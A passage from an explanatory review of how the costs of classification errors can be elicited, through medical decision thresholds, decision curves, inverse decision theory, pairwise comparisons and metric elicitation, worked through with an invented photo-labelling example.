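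The patient's condition makes an even bigger difference. The South African researchers gave doctors written case descriptions (vignettes) with varying probabilities of tuberculosis and inferred the threshold from their decisions. For hospital patients with possible tuberculosis outside the brain, the threshold fell from 79.6 percent if the patient was stable to 3.4 percent if not. The implied cost ratios, 0.26 and 28, differ by a factor of more than 100. For unstable patients with possible tuberculous meningitis, the measured threshold was 0 percent, probably because the actual threshold was too low for the vignettes to measure. Taken literally, 0 percent would make the cost of a missed case infinite. A cost matrix with the labels "tuberculosis" and "no tuberculosis" would assign the same cost to all of these missed cases.

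Some methods give more consistent answers. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) had groups of postgraduate health students list the harms of acting wrongly and of wrongly failing to act, discuss them, and divide 100 points among them. The threshold is the share of points given to the harms of acting wrongly. Four groups arrived at thresholds between 50 and 53 percent for giving the longer and more toxic treatment for drug-resistant tuberculosis, although one of them had started at 61 and moved to 52 when it repeated the exercise. Vignettes gave a threshold of 36 percent for the same decision. On a decision about HIV treatment, one group settled on 24 percent and another on 42.

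These differences matter less than they seem, because the ratio changes slowly in the middle of the range. Thresholds of 50 and 36 percent imply ratios of 1 and 1.8, and the two HIV groups' thresholds imply 3.1 and 1.4. The method has not yet been shown to work for an error a hundred times worse than its opposite, where respondents would have to give 99 points to one side and 1 to the other.

Members of the public have answered a similar question about cancer screening: how many false alarms would they accept to save one life? *Exploring public preferences and demand for ovarian cancer screening* reports an average of 205 and compares it with earlier work on breast cancer. One of those earlier studies found 48. In another, 63 percent of women thought 500 or more was reasonable, and 37 percent would accept 10,000, so answers within a single survey differed by more than a factor of 20.

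Such answers may not guide what people want done. *Mammography screening* studied citizens who learned about breast cancer screening and discussed it. It asked them how many deaths the programme would have to prevent, how many overdiagnoses they would accept in return, and whether the programme should continue. At the start, only 21 percent made a recommendation that fitted their own stated limits, compared with 40 percent after the discussions.

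Still, doctors do have thresholds for treating patients, although the formula may not convert them into the right costs. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, cases in which the benefits and harms of treatment varied. More of them treated when the benefits were larger relative to the harms, as the theory predicts. But a model that combined calculation with intuition and regret explained their choices better than expected utility alone, even though the researchers had told them the calculated threshold.

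### Net benefit over a range of thresholds

When thresholds vary this much, one option is to avoid choosing one. Vickers and colleagues use a method called decision curve analysis, which scores a predictive model at many thresholds. The score at each threshold p is its net benefit:

**net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p)**

Here n is the number of patients. The threshold p determines both who gets treated (patients whose predicted probability is at least p) and how much each false positive lowers the model's score. An analyst repeats the calculation over a range of thresholds, plots the results as a curve, and compares them with treating everyone and with treating no one, which always scores zero.

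Vickers and colleagues apply this to 740 men who had biopsies for suspected prostate cancer, 192 of whom had the disease. Their model predicts cancer from age, a physical examination and two blood measurements. The table compares the model's net benefit with the net benefit of biopsying every man, which is calculated from the 192 cancers.

| Threshold | Implied cost ratio | Biopsy for every man | Biopsy by the model |
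|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent | 5.7 | 0.129 | 0.159 |
| 25 percent | 3.0 | 0.013 | 0.117 |
| 35 percent | 1.9 | −0.139 | 0.094 |

At a threshold of 25 percent, using the model is as good as finding 11.7 cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. The model beats both alternatives at thresholds from about 10 to about 90 percent. Vickers and colleagues guess that most men's thresholds lie between 10 and 40 percent, because a man with a threshold of 50 percent would have to think an unnecessary biopsy as bad as a missed cancer. If they are right, the model is worth using for most men without asking each man for his threshold.

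*A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral* (Chunta, Gilbert and colleagues, 2026) calculates net benefit at thresholds from 0 to 95 percent and reports the consequences per 1,000 patients at several of them. Such a wide range covers almost any preference, but it makes it less likely that one model will have the highest net benefit at every threshold. When two models' net benefit curves cross, the choice between them depends on the threshold, so someone still has to elicit it.

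Even when one model is clearly better than the others, someone must still choose the threshold for acting on its predictions. Once a hospital has adopted the prostate model, each man can apply his own threshold to his predicted risk. But a photo service must choose a single cutoff for the gorilla label that applies to everyone who might appear in a picture, and most of them will never have answered a question about it.

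### Gambles and unlabelled photos

A threshold compares two errors, but the photo service needs the costs of many errors in one unit. The standard gamble, a method from decision theory that health researchers often use, applies the same idea to outcomes. The respondent chooses between a middling outcome for certain and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. For example, a patient might choose between living with a chronic illness and having an operation that kills with probability p and otherwise cures the illness. If the patient is indifferent when p is 10 percent, living with the illness is a tenth as bad as death.

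Laidlaw and Russell (2021) point out in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that ordinary decisions under uncertainty are also choices between lotteries. A doctor who treats a patient without a firm diagnosis accepts some chance of a needless treatment in exchange for some chance of a cure.

For the photo service, the best label for a photo of a person could be "person" and the worst "gorilla", which has a cost of 100 in the invented example. The respondent would choose between the label "dog" for certain and a lottery that gives "gorilla" with probability p and "person" otherwise. Since "dog" has a cost of 40, the respondent would be indifferent when p is 40 percent. For "statue", which has a cost of 1, the point of indifference is 1 percent, so an answer of 2 percent would double its estimated cost.

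Linking two gambles avoids such small probabilities. If some other error costs 10, a respondent can compare "statue" with that error, then that error with "gorilla", and both answers should be 10 percent. Someone who answers 12 percent each time puts the cost of "statue" at 1.44, which is closer to the correct value of 1 than 2 is. This method requires an extra question, and respondents' mistakes multiply if the chain gets long.

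Nobody running a photo service ever faces these lotteries. A more natural question uses a choice that the service really has, which is to leave a photo unlabelled. Suppose the network thinks that a photo shows a gorilla but gives some probability p that it shows a person. How small would p have to be before the respondent would attach the label? If leaving the photo unlabelled costs 1 and a correct label costs nothing, the two options are equally good when p·C(i,j) = 1, so:

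**C(i,j) = 1/p**

This reverses the earlier calculation of cutoffs. In the invented example, leaving a photo unlabelled costs 0.5, which makes the gorilla error 200 times as bad. A respondent with those costs would answer 0.5 percent for "gorilla", 1.25 percent for "dog" and 50 percent for "statue". Errors milder than leaving the photo unlabelled have no threshold, because the respondent would attach the label whatever the probability.

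All the answers are in the same unit only if an unlabelled photo always costs the same. That may not be true, since users may care more about finding some things than others. Write a(k) for the cost of leaving a photo unlabelled when its correct label is k. Suppose the service is considering label i, and the correct label is j with probability p and i otherwise. Leaving the photo unlabelled then has an expected cost of p·a(j) + (1 − p)·a(i), and attaching label i has an expected cost of p·C(i,j). Setting the two equal gives:

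**C(i,j) = a(j) + a(i)·(1 − p)/p**

Suppose a missing label costs 1 on a photo of a gorilla or a person but only 0.2 on a photo of a statue. If a respondent gives a threshold of 1 percent for both "gorilla" and "statue" on photos of people, the implied error costs are 100 for "gorilla" and 20.8 for "statue", whereas the simple formula would give 100 for both. *Reconciling Binary Replicates*, which deals with repeated yes-or-no tests, allows for such differences by giving an inconclusive answer one cost when the truth is yes and another when it is no. The photo service could similarly elicit one missing-label cost for each of its 1,000 labels, adding little to the 999,000 error costs.

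The bigger problem is the number of questions, since every error type has its own threshold. People may find it easier to accept or reject a stated probability than to name one. If the possible answers run from 50 percent down to 0.1 percent in nine steps, finding where a respondent switches takes up to four yes-or-no choices. The whole matrix would then take about 4 million choices, or 11,100 hours at ten seconds each. The 999 errors on photos of people would take about 11 hours, which one patient respondent could manage over a few days.

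Respondents would still have to judge tiny probabilities for the most severe errors. An error 1,000 times as bad as an unlabelled photo has a threshold of 0.1 percent, and one 10,000 times as bad has a threshold of 0.01 percent. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference. Asking about numbers of photos instead may help. For example, a respondent could be told that one photo in a batch of 1,000 labelled "gorilla" shows a person, and asked whether to keep all the labels or remove them all. The batch size at which the respondent is indifferent equals the error's cost, measured in unlabelled photos. However, when Mittman's physicians answered one question about a probability and one about a number of patients, their answers were unrelated.

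### Net benefit with more than two categories

Decision curves deal with yes-or-no predictions, so researchers who have more categories usually draw several. In *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*, Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) combine the curves into one score. They use it to compare ways of sorting patients with diarrhoea in Bangladesh into no, some or severe dehydration. They turn the three categories into two yes-or-no questions: whether the dehydration is severe, and whether there is any at all. Each question has its own threshold and its own net benefit, which is expressed as a share of a perfect model's. The overall score is a weighted average of the two shares.

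In general, K+1 categories need K thresholds and K weights that add up to 1, so there are 2K − 1 numbers to choose. The three levels of dehydration need 3 numbers, compared with 5 for a full cost matrix, and 1,000 labels need 1,997, compared with 998,999.

Quintana and colleagues assumed these numbers rather than eliciting them. They set thresholds of 5 to 15 percent for severe dehydration and 60 to 80 percent for any dehydration, weighted the severe category about twice as heavily, and then varied the assumptions. The new models beat the World Health Organization's guidelines whatever the weights, so the ranking didn't depend on anyone's preferences, but the scores did. The model for young children achieved between 38 and 52 percent of the possible benefit, depending on how the researchers distributed the thresholds. They acknowledge that it may be difficult to find out which thresholds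 and weights clinicians hold.

Using fewer inputs loses some distinctions between errors. If each question compares one label with all the others, a wrong "gorilla" label has the same cost whether the photo shows a dog or a person, even though the second error is much worse. Quintana's method can also compare each category with a single baseline category. With "person" as the baseline, the 999 thresholds would cover every confusion between "person" and another category, but confusing "medicine" with "sweets" would have no threshold of its own.

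Separate thresholds can also contradict each other. Suppose a patient has a 12 percent chance of severe dehydration, a 40 percent chance of some dehydration and a 48 percent chance of none. If the thresholds are 10 percent for severe dehydration and 70 percent for any dehydration, the patient should be treated for severe dehydration but, with a 52 percent chance of any, doesn't qualify as dehydrated. That is tolerable in a score for comparing models, but a service that must assign one label needs a rule that always picks one, such as minimizing expected cost under a cost matrix.

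### Inferring costs from past decisions

Asking people for thresholds may be unnecessary if they have already made enough decisions. Inverse decision theory infers the costs that would make those decisions the best ones. Because physicians are poor at estimating the probabilities that direct questions require, Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, derived thresholds from physicians' treatment recommendations.

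Laidlaw and Russell give the first statistical analysis of how many decisions it takes to infer a person's error costs. The person repeatedly makes a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Laidlaw and Russell rescale the costs so that a false positive costs c and a false negative costs 1 − c. The best policy is then to say yes whenever the probability that yes is correct is at least c. An analyst who knows that probability for every case can sort the cases by it and look for where the decisions switch from no to yes.

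Cases with an obvious answer reveal nothing about c. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of a traveller who may have a dangerous disease. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, nobody would impose a quarantine, however much they value public health over freedom of movement. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different values will decide differently. Their main result turns this into a number. To find c to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe m decisions, where:

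**m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)**

The term p_c measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If they are spread evenly over all probabilities, p_c is 1. Suppose the true threshold is 1 percent and the analyst wants to be 95 percent sure. Finding the threshold to within half a percentage point takes 738 decisions and leaves the cost ratio between 66 and 199. Narrowing the ratio to between 90 and 110 takes about 3,700 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, both estimates take ten times as many decisions. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reduce the number of decisions by more than a constant factor, and that if every case is certain, no number of decisions is enough.

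The useful cases are close to the threshold, which for a severe error is far from even odds. To learn the cost of calling a person a gorilla, an analyst needs decisions about photos with perhaps a 0.5 percent chance of showing a person. Human moderators won't supply them, because they can usually see whether a photo shows a person and so don't face the uncertainty that would reveal the cost. The analyst can instead learn it from the decisions of people who choose the network's cutoffs without seeing each photo.

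Google's removal of the gorilla label was a decision of this kind. If even the photos the network rated most likely to show gorillas had a 1 in 1,000 chance of showing a person, refusing to label them would imply that Google considered calling a person a gorilla at least 1,000 times as bad as leaving a photo unlabelled. But Google may also have stopped trusting the network's probabilities, and we can't tell from the decision alone which explanation is right.

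This ambiguity affects the whole approach, which assumes that the analyst and the decision-maker both have the correct probabilities. A doctor who wants to treat at a risk of 5 percent but overestimates every risk fivefold will start treating at a true risk of 1 percent. The analyst will then infer a cost ratio of 99 instead of the doctor's real ratio of 19. Laidlaw and Russell concede that analysts rarely know the true probabilities and would have to estimate them. They also assume that people minimise expected cost, but note that real people may not.

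They do allow for some kinds of error. A busy doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the analyst knows this, they can recalculate each probability from those two measurements, and the formula for the number of decisions still holds. If the analyst doesn't know which information the doctor used, the required number grows with 1/ε², so halving the margin of error takes about four times as many decisions. Even this requires a technical condition that keeps different explanations of the doctor's behaviour distinguishable. If the analyst knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best ones, even unlimited data won't determine the costs.

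Laidlaw and Russell study decisions with two options but argue that choices among many can be broken down into pairs. With 1,000 labels, each pair would need enough borderline cases. No photo is borderline between a turtle and a jet ski, so the costs of confusing them would remain unknown, but for the same reason those costs would hardly affect the regret.

An analyst can also estimate c separately for different groups. If doctors treat insured and uninsured patients at different thresholds, for example, comparing the estimates shows whether the doctors weigh the same mistake differently. The same comparison could show how the cost of one error type depends on who is in the photo, provided each group has enough borderline decisions.

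Earlier work on cervical screening shows what can happen when the observed decisions aren't the best ones. Standard care began with a smear test. An abnormal smear led to a closer examination, an abnormal examination led to a biopsy, and a biopsy that confirmed a precancerous lesion led to treatment. In *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004) assumed that this sequence was optimal and used published test accuracies and data from 624 women to find which costs would make it so. They found, for instance, that skipping the biopsy would be better if treating a healthy woman cost less than 1.4 times as much as the biopsy. They also found that the ratio of costs to benefits had to be at least 0.0862. Under the threshold formula, this means that failing to treat a lesion is at most 11.6 times as bad as treating a healthy woman.

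These are limits on the costs, not estimates, because a single policy is optimal for a range of costs. *Inverse decision theory* (Swartz, Cox and colleagues, 2006) mapped this range more fully and found evidence in favour of standard care. A year later, the same five researchers concluded in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007) that standard care was probably not optimal and that taking a biopsy from every woman with an abnormal smear would be better. If so, the limits from 2004 describe the costs that would justify a policy doctors happened to follow, and those costs may not be ones that any doctor or patient would accept. Davies and colleagues suggest checking whether the inferred range contains reasonable values, but an analyst needs some idea of what the errors cost before doing so.

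## Comparing errors or classifiers in pairs

Threshold questions require respondents to think about probabilities, which many people find difficult. It is easier to say which of two things is worse. A designer can show respondents two errors, such as a person labelled "gorilla" and a person labelled "statue", or two classifiers, each with a count of the mistakes it makes. Choosing between errors only ranks them, while choosing between classifiers can also show how much worse one kind of error is than another. This is because a classifier that makes fewer insulting errors may make more harmless ones, and the respondent has to decide how many more are acceptable.

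### Which of two errors is worse

The standard way to turn pairwise choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The model gives every item a positive number s, called its strength, and predicts how often one item beats another:

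**P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))**

Here an error "beats" another when a respondent calls it the worse of the two. If respondents call A worse than B in three-quarters of their answers, A has three times B's strength. If they also call B worse than C three-quarters of the time, A has nine times C's strength, and the model predicts that 90 percent of people would call A worse than C, even if nobody has compared them.

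The model therefore needs only 998,999 strength ratios to describe the roughly 499 billion pairs formed by the photo service's 999,000 error types. But it assumes that the errors have a consistent order. If most people say that A is worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, no set of strengths can reproduce their answers.

The strengths measure how much people agree, so they can't be used directly as costs. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the assumptions that connect agreement to cost. Every item has a fixed true value, each person judges it with some personal bias, and the differences between biases follow the bell-shaped logistic distribution. If two items are close in value, some people's biases outweigh the gap, and the share of people who choose the "wrong" item shows how big the gap is. If the gap is larger than anyone's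 bias, everyone gives the same answer, and the answers can't be used to tell how much larger it is.

Suppose 20 respondents all say that labelling a person "gorilla" is worse than labelling a person "statue". The best-fitting ratio of strengths is infinite, since a higher ratio always makes unanimous answers more likely. At 95 percent confidence, the answers rule out only ratios below about 6. A thousand unanimous answers would raise that limit to about 330. The respondents would probably give the same answers whether the gorilla error is ten times or ten thousand times as bad.

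Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, make the same point about training language models. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous medical advice. Because both preferences are nearly unanimous, the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Likewise, if everyone agreed that labelling a dog "horse" is slightly worse than labelling it "wolf", the model would treat that slight difference as enormous.

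Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method can always find the model its developer would like best if its only data are which responses people preferred. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts, but each win is worth only 0.2, while the other model corrects a medical error, which is worth 100. A new version of the photo service could similarly win on most photos and still be worse overall.

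Ranking all 999,000 errors would also take at least log₂(999,000!) yes-or-no comparisons, or about 18.5 million. This is because there are 999,000! possible orders (999,000 × 998,999 × … × 1), and each answer can at best halve the number that remain. At ten seconds per comparison and $15 an hour, the ranking would take about 51,300 hours and cost $770,000 in wages, even if nobody gave an inconsistent answer.

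A designer who only wants approximate strengths can ask fewer questions, but the comparisons must still connect every error to every other, directly or through a chain. That takes at least 998,999 comparisons. Accurate estimates also need more than one answer per compared pair. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) notes that, for a fixed list of items, the estimates converge on the true values if the comparisons link all the items and the number of answers for each compared pair keeps growing.

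### How many of one error equal one of another

The designer can recover the missing information by asking whether the service should prevent one photo of a person labelled "gorilla" or N photos of people labelled "statue", rather than asking which error is worse. The value of N at which the respondent is indifferent is the ratio of the two costs. With the invented costs of 100 and 1 used earlier, N would be 100. Whitfill and Slocum state the same principle for improvements: an improvement worth 5 must be exactly as valuable as five improvements worth 1 each. Ratings from 1 to 5 don't have this property.

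As with thresholds, respondents can accept or reject stated values of N instead of naming one. If each value is double the last, from 1 to 16,384, comparing every error with one common reference takes about 4 million choices, the same as the threshold method. That is less than a quarter of what a complete sort requires, and it gives costs to within a factor of two. Sorting needs so many comparisons because most of them separate errors that are almost equally bad, which makes little difference to the labels.

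These questions assume that harms add up. A respondent may insist that no number of people labelled "statue" is as bad as one person labelled "gorilla", perhaps because only the "gorilla" label insults and harms the person. Such an answer sets only a lower limit on the ratio, but the decision rule needs a specific ratio.

Money can also provide a common unit. Whitfill and Slocum had five people say how much they would pay to replace one language model's response with a better one, and collected over 25,000 of these judgements. The labellers reported that each judgement took 6 to 10 percent longer than just choosing the better response. The amounts also show how much better a response is, whereas a simple choice would record any preference as a single win. For example, one judgement had a value of 6.34, where the worse response was just a spreadsheet error message, and another had a value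 of 0.13, where both responses were accurate but one was more informative.

A model trained on these amounts predicted held-out amounts with 56 percent less squared error than one trained on plain choices. Plain choices therefore lack some of the information in the amounts, but this doesn't show that the amounts are right, because the test used more amounts of the same kind. The amounts were also hypothetical, since nobody had to pay them. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale, which would hide any real difference in how strongly people feel overall.

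### Which of two classifiers is better

Choosing between classifiers puts the same trade-off in a more realistic setting. Suppose two versions of the service differ only in their errors. Per million photos, version A labels 10 people "gorilla" and 2,000 people "statue", while version B labels 30 people "gorilla" and 500 people "statue". A respondent who prefers A would accept 1,500 more statue errors to avoid 20 gorilla errors, so they must consider a gorilla error more than 75 times as bad as a statue error. If they switch to B when A's statue errors rise to 4,000, the ratio must be below 175. A cost of 100 for a gorilla error and 1 for a statue error fits both answers.

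The counts come from each version's confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each label for each true label. Multiplying each entry by the cost of the corresponding error and adding the results gives the classifier's average cost. In *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2019) developed a systematic way to infer the costs from choices between confusion matrices. They call it metric elicitation because a performance metric is a formula that scores classifiers.

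The method's questions cover only confusion matrices that some classifier could produce. With two labels, such as "cancer" and "no cancer", two numbers describe the matrix, which are the share of patients who are sick and correctly diagnosed and the share who are healthy and correctly cleared. On a graph of these two numbers, the possible classifiers fill a convex region with two corners, one for the classifier that always answers "cancer" and one for the classifier that always answers "no cancer". The best classifiers lie on the upper edge between these corners, and each answers "cancer" when the probability of cancer reaches some threshold.

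Under mild assumptions, every point on this edge is the best choice for exactly one ratio of costs. As the threshold rises from 0 to 1, the classifiers therefore get better in the respondent's eyes up to a single peak and then get worse. The search for the peak works like this:

1. Mark five evenly spaced thresholds across the current range, which starts as 0 to 1.
2. Ask the respondent to compare each classifier with the next one, which takes four questions.
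3. Keep the half of the range that contains the peak.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, then take its midpoint.

Suppose a respondent considers a missed cancer seven times as bad as a false alarm. The threshold formula from the previous section puts the peak at 0.125. In the first round, the respondent prefers the classifier with a threshold of 0.25 to the one at 0.5, so the search keeps the range from 0 to 0.5. After the second round the range is 0 to 0.25, and after five rounds and 20 questions it is about 0.11 to 0.14. Each round halves the range, so the number of questions grows only with the logarithm of the precision. Hiranandani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this growth rate.

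The original version searches for an angle instead of a threshold. Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so a single angle between 0 and 90 degrees can represent them as a direction on the graph. Using an angle becomes useful when there are more than two labels.

### Searching for more than one ratio

Hiranandani's doctoral thesis, *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (2021), extends the method to longer lists of labels in two ways. The simpler version finds one weight for each true label. Errors on photos of people can then count more than errors on photos of dogs, but labelling a person "gorilla" counts the same as labelling them "statue". The search compares a reference label, such as "person", with each of the others in turn. For each pair, it uses classifiers that output only those two labels and finds the ratio of their weights by repeated halving.

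The full version finds a separate weight for every error type, which is harder because the region of possible confusion matrices can have flat faces. On a flat face, many matrices are equally good, and different costs can share the same best matrix. Hiranandani therefore restricts the questions to a sphere inside the region, centred on the matrix of a classifier that guesses at random. Because a sphere has no flat parts, it has a single best point, which lies in the direction that reduces each error in proportion to its cost. Finding that point reveals the relative costs.

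With q error types, describing a direction takes q − 1 angles. For 1,000 labels, that is 998,999 angles, the same as the number of free costs counted earlier. The method searches for the best value of each angle in turn, holding the others fixed. It needs more than one cycle through the angles because changing one can change the best values of the others. In the simulations, two cycles were enough.

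The guarantees rest on an assumption about mistakes. The respondent must always answer correctly if the two classifiers differ in value by more than some amount ε_Ω, and may answer wrongly only if they are closer than that. Let K be the number of labels and ε the width at which each search stops. Hiranandani proves one theorem for each version:

- **One weight per label:** after a number of questions proportional to (K − 1)·log(1/ε), no weight is off by more than a constant times ε + √ε_Ω.
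- **One weight per error type:** after a number of questions proportional to (q − 1)·log(π/2ε) for each cycle, the distance between the estimated and true weights is at most a constant times √q·(ε + √(ε_Ω/λ)), where λ is the radius of the sphere and must be much larger than ε_Ω.

Real people also make mistakes on easy questions. One early mistake can make the search permanently discard the half of the range that contains the right answer. Hiranandani suggests asking each question several times and taking the majority answer, but leaves this for future work.

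In the simulations, invented respondents answered according to known weights. At a tolerance of 0.01, the simpler version took 56 questions for three labels and 84 for four. The full version took 320 and 704. The recovered weights usually matched the true ones to two decimal places, and the rest were off by about 0.01. Hiranandani also tested the simpler version on classifiers built from real data, with 100 randomly chosen sets of weights. On the largest dataset, with 78,823 examples and three labels, every weight came within 0.12 of its true value. The method sometimes failed to get closer because a finite dataset allows only certain confusion matrices, and the search can get stuck at the nearest one.

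### The method with 1,000 labels

The question counts in the simulations follow two formulas, in which ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up:

**one weight per label: 4(K − 1)·⌈log₂(1/ε)⌉**

**one weight per error type: 8(q − 1)·⌈log₂(π/2ε)⌉, where q = K(K − 1)**

The table applies them at a tolerance of 0.01, assuming that two cycles are always enough.

| Labels | One weight per label | One weight per error type |
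|---|---|---|
| 3 | 56 | 320 |
| 4 | 84 | 704 |
| 7 | 168 | 2,624 |
| 1,000 | 27,972 | 63,935,936 |

The full version requires 2,624 questions even for seven labels, whereas the dermatologists who filled in a cost table for seven skin diagnoses had to choose only 42 numbers for the errors.

The simpler version is practical for 1,000 labels. It would need about 28,000 questions, which would take 78 hours at ten seconds each, and each question would involve only two figures per classifier, such as the shares of people and dogs it labels correctly. But this version doesn't distinguish an insult from a harmless mistake on the same photo, which is the distinction the service most needs.

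The full version would take 64 million questions, or about 178,000 hours at ten seconds each. Nobody could answer that quickly, because each question would show two tables of a million cells each. At one cell per second, a respondent would need 23 days without a break to read both. The two tables could also differ almost everywhere, since changing one angle affects every weight after it in the list. *MLMC* (2025) tested a new evaluation tool against spreadsheets of confusion matrices, using a dataset with seven labels, chosen as a "reasonable number".

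The classifiers in these questions would also be useless. A random guesser spreads the photos of each true label evenly over 1,000 labels. The rarest true label accounts for at most a thousandth of all photos, so each of its errors occurs on at most one photo in a million. No error rate can fall below zero, so the radius of the sphere is at most one millionth. Within that radius, accuracy rises most when every error is reduced equally, and the gain is at most 0.1 percentage points. Random guessing is right 0.1 percent of the time, so the best classifier in any question would be wrong on at least 99.8 percent of photos. Any two classifiers would differ by at most two photos in a million on any error type.

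The answers would also guarantee little accuracy. Hiranandani reports that two cycles give the weights to within √q·ε, which is about 10 for 1,000 labels. The weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, so any two sets of weights are at most about 1.4 apart, and a margin of 10 excludes none of them. Reducing the margin to 0.1 would take a tolerance of 0.0001 and about 112 million questions.

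Hiranandani and colleagues suggest that a company could also get its answers from A/B tests, by giving two groups of users different classifiers and seeing which group uses the product more. For the photo service, every question would then expose real users to the errors being compared, and no company would release a service that is wrong on almost every photo.

A designer can avoid most of these problems by changing only two error types at a time, as in the example of versions A and B. Each question then shows four numbers and can use realistic versions of the service. But this amounts to asking how many of one error are as bad as one of another. It no longer requires a search over angles, though it still requires several answers for every error type.

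### Ten people and a cancer test

Ali, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice*, tried the two-label method on ten people aged 25 to 28 and knew of no earlier test with human respondents. Half the participants had no knowledge of machine learning, and none reported more than some knowledge of healthcare. They compared pairs of classifiers that used nine measurements to predict whether a patient had cancer. A website showed the two classifiers' confusion matrices side by side as flow charts and bar charts, with all numbers out of 100 patients.

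The search stopped when the range of thresholds was narrower than 0.05, which took five rounds and 20 questions. Participants then answered 15 random questions of the same kind, without being told that the search was over. Ali and colleagues checked how often each person's answers matched the preferences implied by their elicited weights.

| Elicited threshold | Cost of a missed cancer relative to a false alarm | Participants | Agreement on the 15 questions |
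|---|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 31 | 2 | 87%, 100% |
| 0.125 | 7.0 | 3 | 87%, 93%, 93% |
| 0.141 | 6.1 | 3 | 87%, 100%, 100% |
| 0.328 | 2.0 | 1 | 73% |
| 0.359 | 1.8 | 1 | 87% |

The average agreement was 91 percent, but the study had no baseline to compare this with, as Ali and colleagues acknowledge. All ten participants considered missed cancers worse than false alarms, so a rule that always chose the classifier with fewer missed cancers might have predicted many of their answers. Another participant's weights would be an even better baseline. If those predicted the answers as well as the participant's own weights did, the search would have revealed little about the individual.

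The ratios are also less precise than they look. For the two people with a threshold of 0.031, the final range was about 0.016 to 0.047, which allows any ratio from 20 to 63. The study could not have reported a ratio above 63 for anyone, so it would have understated the ratio for a participant who considered a missed cancer 100 times as bad. Six of the ten participants had a ratio of 6.1 or 7.0. They may really have agreed, but the test data covered only about 350 patients, so many neighbouring thresholds probably gave the same or nearly the same confusion matrix.

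In interviews afterwards, no participant could say with full confidence how many times worse one error was than the other. They found it easier to compare the matrices than to put a number on the costs, which Ali and colleagues take as evidence that the method is useful. Their difficulty could also mean they had no definite ratio in mind and the search produced one anyway. The high agreement on the 15 questions suggests they at least answered consistently, but a simple habit, such as looking mainly at the missed cancers, could also produce consistent answers.

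The participants also asked for a description of what each error would mean for a patient, financially or emotionally. They could see from the numbers how often each error occurred, but they had to imagine how bad it was. Such descriptions would matter even more for the photo service, because someone who doesn't know the history of "gorilla" as an insult might treat it as one more animal label.

Rough weights may be good enough for choosing between classifiers. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) simulated a million pairs of confusion matrices and compared several ways of ranking them. Accuracy was the best of the standard measures and put 8.7 percent of the pairs in the wrong order. Utilities with random errors added (standard deviation 0.1) got only 4 percent wrong. These figures are averages over many invented sets of utilities, so the results could be worse when one rare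 error is far more serious than the others.

### Later versions of the method

Some later work lets respondents express more complicated preferences. *Fair Performance Metric Elicitation* (2020) adds weights for differences in error rates between groups, so a respondent could object to a photo service that mislabels Black people more often than white people, even if it makes few errors overall. In *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond*, Hiranandani, Mathur and colleagues (2022) allow costs that grow faster than the number of errors, which could represent the view that each insulting label does more damage than the one before. They tested the method only on simulated respondents.

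*Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation* (Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues, 2025) adds features that a confusion matrix doesn't show, such as a classifier's price or speed. If price is one of them, the weights can be used to express the costs of errors in money. The method took 120 questions with two labels and two extra features, and 200 with three of each. But it builds on the version with one weight per label, so it can't distinguish between kinds of misclassification. Bhateja and colleagues did not test it on people. They used only synthetic data, in which they chose the exact trade-off between accuracy and the other features.

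In *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026) present a method that shows respondents real examples with the answers that two classifiers gave. They argue that abstract matrices may be unrealistic and hard for non-experts to compare. The classifiers can give several possible labels when they are unsure, and the method elicits a single number that sets how much a longer list of labels reduces the value of a correct answer. For their main simulated user, a correct answer with two labels was worth 60 percent as much as a correct answer with one.

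The method chooses examples on which the two classifiers would be equally good if the number were in the middle of its possible range, so the respondent's choice rules out half the range. Across six datasets, each of the five rounds needed between 4 and 12 examples, few enough for a person to review. Lopes de Souza and colleagues leave tests with real users for later, so the ten people in the cancer study are still the only human respondents in any of this work on metric elicitation.

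The photo service could show respondents a dozen photos with the labels from two versions, which would be much easier to understand than a million-cell table. But a dozen photos can only reveal moderate cost ratios. If one version labels a person "gorilla" and the other makes harmless mistakes on the remaining 11 photos, a respondent who prefers the second version has shown only that the insult is more than 11 times as bad as a harmless mistake.

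## Scoring errors on several kinds of harm

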